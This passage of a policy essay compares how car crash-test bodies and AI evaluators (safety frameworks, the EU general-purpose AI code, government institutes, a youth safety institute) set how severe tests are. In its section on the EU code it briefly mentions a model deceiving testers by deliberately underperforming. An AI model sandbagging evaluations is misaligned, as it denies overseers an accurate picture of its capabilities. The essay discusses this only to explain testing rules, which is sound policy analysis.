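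All this can take more than a decade. In laws passed in 2012, 2015 and 2021, Congress ordered NHTSA to write 57 rules. NHTSA's *Rulemaking Status Report* (2024) counts 38 of them as complete. Four of the 21 rules ordered in 2012 were still unfinished twelve years later. GAO found that the agency properly scheduled only the final review of a rule, not the research and drafting before it. NHTSA's staff has also fallen, from a peak of 790 employees in 2024 to 554 in January 2026.

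Regulators can try to delay a rule even after it is final. In 2024 NHTSA required automatic emergency braking on new cars from September 2029, and in November 2026 it proposed to move the deadline to September 2031. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that NHTSA's administrator said the technology had not progressed as much as expected, and that the group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

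The process is slow, but it gives the public a level that applies to every new car, with the reasons on record. In its 2000 air bag rule, NHTSA explained that it had picked the top speed for the unbelted test because it was uncertain how to protect adults and children at the same time. Critics could then challenge particular assumptions, which had been impossible in 1970, when the agency's predecessor gave no reason for choosing 30 mph.

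### A government rating

Taxpayers also pay for NHTSA's star ratings. NHTSA's pedestrian test took more than ten years, although one might expect the ratings to change faster than the law because a poor rating doesn't keep a car off the market. The agency was already planning the test in December 2015 (NHTSA, 2015). It made the final decision in November 2024, to start with 2026 models, and then postponed the start by a year. Shepardson (2025) reports that the delay followed a request from a group representing nearly all major carmakers, which complained that NHTSA hadn't published the test procedures. The complaint was fair, since carmakers can't prepare a car for a test without knowing how it will be run. The first results cover 2027 models, and 102 models from 10 manufacturers met the criteria, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety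 Test Results*.

The timetable NHTSA proposed in August 2026 would cause further delays. Besides the two-year delay to the crashworthiness ratings, PRIA lists a one-year delay to a rating for crash-avoidance technology. Ratings for systems that detect drowsy drivers would begin with 2036 models.

Some of the proposed changes make sense. NHTSA wants to drop a test of how side air bags affect people sitting out of position, because the results are hard to reproduce and haven't correlated with real injuries. But buyers will have to rely on the existing star ratings for longer, and nearly all manufacturers now earn four or five stars. The National Consumers League's *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program* calls the rating "a mere participation trophy".

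### An institute that insurers fund

More than 100 insurance companies fund IIHS. IIHS's *Membership* says that each contributes in proportion to the premiums it collects, and that together they write 94% of private car liability insurance in the United States. Carmakers contribute nothing, so they can't threaten to withdraw funding after a bad result.

IIHS can change a test without holding a public consultation, and it has no fixed schedule for doing so. IIHS's *Who we are* describes how carmakers learn to pass a test and IIHS then introduces a tougher one. When IIHS began rating cars in 1995, about half did badly in the frontal test, but virtually every new car now does well in it. Tougher tests can be slow to arrive, though. The small-overlap test came 17 years after the first frontal test, and the heavier side test 18 years after the original.

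The insurers also supply data through an affiliated institute, which collects claims going back to 1981 from companies that write about 85% of premiums, along with details of the insured cars and drivers. The institute can therefore calculate how often a model's owners make an injury claim, as well as the total number of claims.

Insurers save money when fewer people get hurt, so their interests mostly match the public's, but they also have interests of their own. In its strategic plan for 2025 to 2029, IIHS says the primary focus of its membership work is keeping current members. It also tells prospective members that it does no lobbying, although in its own history it includes itself among the safety advocates who "lobbied for decades" for air bags.

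### A consortium with a fixed schedule

Euro NCAP began in the 1990s because people worried that legal standards weren't keeping up with technology and the dangers on the road. European governments, motoring clubs, consumer organisations and insurance bodies support it. A full assessment costs several hundred thousand euros and uses at least six cars, four of which are wrecked.

Euro NCAP makes its criteria stricter every three years, whether or not most cars already earn the top rating. Each rating expires after six years. A model still on sale then becomes "unrated" unless the manufacturer replaces it or Euro NCAP tests it again.

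The 2026 revision shows how quickly Euro NCAP can adjust a level. In one frontal test, the car and a movable barrier move towards each other at a combined 100 km/h. Euro NCAP raised the barrier's weight from 1,400 to 1,500 kg because European cars had become heavier. It also put more emphasis on monitoring drivers' attention. NHTSA's proposal would leave drowsiness monitoring until ten model years later.

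| | Who pays | How the level changes | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's legal standards | Taxpayers | Proposal, public comment, final rule, often a lawsuit | Years, sometimes more than a decade |
| NHTSA's ratings | Taxpayers | Public notice and comment | More than ten years for the pedestrian test |
| IIHS | Insurers, in proportion to premiums | Researchers add a harder test once most cars do well | No schedule; 17 and 18 years for two major changes |
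| Euro NCAP | Governments, motoring clubs, consumer and insurance bodies | Scheduled revision | Every three years |

### Euro NCAP's complaint about American politics

Euro NCAP's secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen, told the trade publication WardsAuto that the Americans are "hamstrung by being a government regulatory body" whose decisions must pass through a divided Congress. His colleague Matthew Avery said that American cars fall far short of European standards for protecting people, especially pedestrians, in a crash.

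Van Ratingen is partly wrong about Congress. It doesn't vote on NHTSA's test procedures, and it has ordered new rules faster than the agency could write them. Politics affects the agency more directly through the president, who appoints its head. The law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes NHTSA as pursuing a deregulatory agenda. Carmakers also have influence. Besides postponing the pedestrian test, the agency gave them an extra 30 days to comment on a proposed rating for automatic braking in reverse (NHTSA, 2026).

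WardsAuto credits Euro NCAP with reducing fatal collisions in Europe, while American road deaths have stayed high. That comparison is weak evidence about test programs, because Americans also drive further, in larger vehicles and on different roads. Avery's point about pedestrians is more convincing. A softer bonnet protects pedestrians but not the car's buyer, so manufacturers have little commercial reason to fit one unless a law requires it or a rating rewards it.

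There is still a good case for the slower American procedure. Euro NCAP can revise its tests every three years partly because they are voluntary. A bad rating reduces a company's sales, but failing a legal test can keep its car off the market, and an agency with that power should have to hear objections and explain its decisions. Taking time can also prevent mistakes. NHTSA dropped its plan for a legal offset test after finding that some of the resulting designs could endanger people in other cars. A careful procedure doesn't guarantee a good test, though, since the air bag tests of the 1990s came out of one and left out children and small women.

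The United States has had some benefit from running both kinds of test. NHTSA used 35 mph in its ratings for 28 years before the law required that speed in tests with belted dummies. By then, carmakers knew the level well and the agency had crash records to judge it by. An AI regulator could also try out a severity level in a published rating before making it compulsory, but it would have to move much faster, because AI models beat the AI Security Institute's first network range in April 2026 and its much harder successor by December.

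### AI developers set their own levels

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how severely to test a model and which results would stop its release, and they describe their approach in documents called safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of these against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores may be low partly because the field is young. But a company that adopted the best practices of all its competitors would score 54%, so most could do much better with existing methods.

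All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many thresholds depend on words like "severe", with no measurable condition. A developer can therefore run a demanding test without an agreed definition of failure, like a crash laboratory with a barrier but no injury criteria. Several companies also measure their risk against their competitors' risk, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking a promise. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.

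The scores measure only what companies wrote, and a company may test more carefully than it promises. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and took their criteria from an earlier proposal by one of the team. Another group might weight the criteria differently, but no weighting seems likely to produce a clear limit on risk from documents that don't contain one.

California requires large developers to publish these frameworks, and a developer can be liable for up to $1 million each time it violates its own, though Stelling and colleagues note that it's unclear what counts as a violation. The law may discourage precise commitments, because it's easier to show that a company broke a promise to make 1,000 attempts per request than a promise to do "appropriate" testing.

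### What the EU code requires of testers

The most specific official rules on severity are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025. Independent experts wrote the code, and signing it is voluntary. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce against developers of these models since August 2, 2026. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

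Appendix 3.2 of the code requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Testers must minimise the risk that they underestimate the model or that it deceives them, for example by deliberately performing badly. They can do this by adjusting the model's computing time and tools, training it further or improving their prompts. The appendix also sets two minimum conditions.

First, testers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the risk they are studying. If the danger is a criminal gang with skilled programmers, the testers have to put in at least as much skill and effort as the gang could. Second, they must "match the expected use context" of the model, for example by giving it equivalent tools. A developer that plans to sell a model as a programming agent therefore can't test it only as a chatbot. The expected use context also includes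 products that the developer is only considering, and uses of similar models that it knows about and can't rule out for its own model.

These rules are sensible because they base the level for misuse on the attacker and the level for ordinary use on the deployment distribution. But they contain no numbers. The developer writes the risk scenario, so it also chooses which attacker to match, and it could choose an amateur who spends only an afternoon on the attack. The general requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation limits how much this could weaken the test, though experts may well disagree about what the state of the art is.

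The code is much more precise elsewhere. Its glossary describes the outside attackers that developers must secure their models against. These attackers are roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target. A similar definition for elicitation would give testers a severity level they could apply to every model.

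The code does set some conditions for the testers' work. It suggests that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most evaluations. Testers should have enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is similar to one the developer has already assessed as safe enough, or a proper search finds nobody qualified.

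Under the code, developers also define their own criteria for acceptable risk. A signatory could test a model at a high severity level, find a serious danger and still release the model because the danger falls within limits the company wrote. The Commission could object, but the code contains no figure it could cite.

Some developers already report the kinds of conditions that Appendix 3.2 mentions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' published tests with the appendix's wording. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in hacking tests and scores over five attempts in some weapons tests. Reporting these conditions helps outsiders compare tests, but it doesn't give them a reason to think that a real attacker would stop after five attempts.

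### Government institutes and industry benchmarks

Governments test models too. The UK's AI Security Institute designs its own ranges and chooses the budgets, tools and defences. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work. These institutes have expertise that few regulators can match, and developers don't choose their results. But they depend on developers for early access to models, and the UK institute can't stop a release.

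They also lack a public standard to compare their results with. The UK's AI Security Institute decided how hard its Zero Energy network should be, but it had to judge the results against OpenAI's own "Critical" category. The institute has called for shared elicitation practices, with common tools and norms, which would at least make it easier to tell whether two laboratories had tried equally hard.

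Industry groups such as MLCommons write benchmarks that any company can use. Their members know the technology well and can agree on a common test faster than a legislature can. But the grades in MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark mostly compare one system with others, so a good grade doesn't mean anyone has decided how many failures the public should accept.

### Audits, federal bills and insurers

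Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The effect on test severity will depend on what the auditors check. If they only check whether a company followed its own framework, they can confirm that it ran the tests it promised but not that the tests were hard enough, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

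*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer newsletter, 2026) describes three federal proposals that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Main difference | Consequence for test severity |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Developers would probably keep most of the choice |
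| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | The regulator would need some level at which to refuse |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Officials could see how a company tests, and courts could put a price on failures |

The right-hand column is an inference from the powers in each bill. A regulator with those powers could still leave the conditions vague. It would also need experts. NHTSA's difficulties suggest that Congress can order standards much faster than an agency can produce them.

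The liability provision could bring in insurers. If developers had to pay for the damage their models cause, they would want insurance, and insurers would want to know which models are risky. They might then fund a laboratory like IIHS and share their claims with it. This would take time, as insurance associations founded IIHS in 1959 and it didn't publish its first crash-test ratings until 1995. Insurers are a poor choice for setting the level for catastrophes. A policy has a maximum payout, so an insurer loses no more from a disaster that kills a million people than from one that just reaches the limit.

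### An institute modelled on crash ratings

The Youth AI Safety Institute, which Common Sense Media launched in May 2026, comes closest to copying the car-rating model. Duffy, in *Child safety lab launching 'independent crash testing' for AI tools*, reports that the institute has a $20 million annual budget and plans to publish guides for parents and benchmarks for companies. Its assessments since the launch give some idea of what it means by a crash test for a chatbot.

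Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI introduced its version for teenagers, and rated the teen version an "Unacceptable Risk". The model refused explicit sexual roleplay, as promised. But when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with a linked parent, no parent received an alert. If the accounts were independent, a system that sent alerts even a quarter of the time would very probably have sent at least one. But an alert system might treat new accounts differently.

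Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the testing didn't reflect how its safeguards work. Google also objected when the institute gave its AI search features the same rating. For that assessment, testers ran more than 2,600 searches from children's accounts with the SafeSearch filter on (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards*).

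These disputes are partly about severity. The Youth AI Safety Institute's experts use everyday, adversarial and longer conversations, and a bad result in an adversarial one means something different from a bad result after a simple question. A carmaker that disagrees with IIHS can repeat the crash at 40 mph with the same barrier, but an AI company can't easily repeat an expert's improvised conversation. The institute says it will turn its assessments into repeatable automated tests over time, and it is working with Harvard researchers to find out which methods are reliable.

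Unlike IIHS, the Youth AI Safety Institute gets some of its funding from makers of products it tests, as it acknowledges. Its donors include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest. The institute says it keeps full control over its results, and Hajdari, in *Margrethe Vestager backs new AI Safety Institute for children*, adds that current employees of funders can't sit on its advisory board. The harsh rating of ChatGPT for Teens is good evidence that OpenAI's connection didn't lead to leniency. But donors can decline to renew their gifts, and an institute that relies on those gifts may find it harder to keep publishing bad ratings. A levy on all developers in proportion to their revenue, like the insurers' contributions to IIHS, would reduce that pressure.

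The institute published its rating 50 days after OpenAI announced the product. No car regulator works that fast, though experts can assess a product more quickly when they can choose the conditions as they go.

### How the candidates compare

| Who would set AI severity | Expertise | Independence from developers | Deployment data | Speed | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | High | None | Full logs | Fast | Low |
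| EU code and Commission | Moderate | Moderate, since developers set acceptable risk | Incident reports | Moderate | Fairly high |
| Government institutes | High, especially in security | High, apart from access to models | Little | Months per test | Moderate |
| MLCommons | High | Mixed | Little | Fairly fast | Low |
| Illinois auditors | Unknown | Depends on who hires them | Depends on their access | Yearly | High, but with no stated level |
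| A new federal regulator | Has to be built | High | Could demand it | Probably slow | Highest |
| Insurers | Low at first | High | Claims, once there are some | Slow to start | Low |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | High on children | Mixed funding | Little | Weeks | Moderate |

Most of these entries are judgments, but the deployment data column is less open to argument. Only developers have full logs, so independent testers may find failures but not know how common they are. Developers can estimate that, but they have a commercial reason to prefer a mild test.

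Expertise and legitimacy also tend to belong to different people. A security researcher may be the best person to say how much skill an attack takes, but that expertise gives them no special standing to decide how many successful attacks a country should tolerate in exchange for a more useful model. Voters, or officials who answer to them, have a better claim to make that choice.

### Whether to split the work

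One way to avoid these conflicts is to give the three parts of the job to different bodies. One would measure exposure, another would write the test, and a public authority would decide how much risk is acceptable. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, already separates some of these roles in a project on automated driving. Its *Measurement Science for Automated Vehicles* describes simulated tests, based on real crashes, that would assess a car's decisions without access to the manufacturer's software. NIST will develop the measurements and let regulators and industry decide what performance is acceptable.

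To see how the split could work for AI, suppose a public authority decides that a chatbot may give at most one harmful reply a day to a certain kind of request. The body that measures exposure finds 10,000 such requests a day, so the chatbot can fail at most once in 10,000 requests. To be 95% confident of this, the test writers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the number of requests doubles, they need about 60,000. The test gets harder as use grows, and the authority doesn't have to change its limit.

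A split would also make it harder for one interest to control the result, since a developer could no longer choose both a mild test and a generous limit. People who disagreed about a result could see whether they were arguing about how often users make a request, how well the model handles it or how much harm society should accept. NHTSA's critics in the air bag dispute often had to separate such questions themselves.

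The main objection is that the three jobs overlap. NIST plans to compare a car's decisions with "optimal" ones that it will define, but people disagree about the best decision when a driver must weigh a small risk to a cyclist against a sudden stop. Whoever writes the test makes choices like this all the time. A strict grader or an unusually difficult set of prompts can make a limit of one failure a day much tighter than the authority intended.

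Separate bodies can also produce work that doesn't fit together, as NHTSA found when a court rejected the dummy specification the agency had borrowed. With three bodies, each could blame the other two after a disaster, and a change in one part might have to wait months while the other bodies update theirs.

For misuse, the first body may have nothing useful to measure, because past logs are a poor guide to future attacks. The authority would have to specify an attacker instead, as the EU code does for theft. For example, the authority might require a model to withstand a team of ten experts with €1 million, and the test writers would then work out what that team could try.

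Car safety offers only limited support for strictly dividing data collection, test writing and level setting among separate institutions. NHTSA does all three for the legal tests, and IIHS does all three for its own ratings. Outsiders have kept both in check because they can use much of the same evidence. GAO and Viano used government crash records to question the ratings, and a second laboratory can buy the same car and crash it again. Open data may therefore matter more than the number of institutions.

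The strongest part of the proposal is moving the choice of acceptable risk from the developer to a public authority. A government institute or an industry group could then write the tests, provided that others can check their work. Measuring exposure would require a law that gives an outside body access to developers' logs and protects users' privacy. Without such a law, the authority would set limits on failures per day but rely on developers to report the number of requests.

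The EU could try this for a single risk without creating a new body. Under the code, developers already have to report deaths linked to their models within 10 days and serious cybersecurity breaches within 5, and later describe the inputs and safeguards involved. The people who chaired the drafting also want the Commission's AI Office to keep adding guidance on how to comply. The office could start by publishing a description of the attacker that hacking tests have to match, and the result at which it would consider the risk unacceptable. Developers would dispute both, but the level would be public and they would no longer choose it privately.
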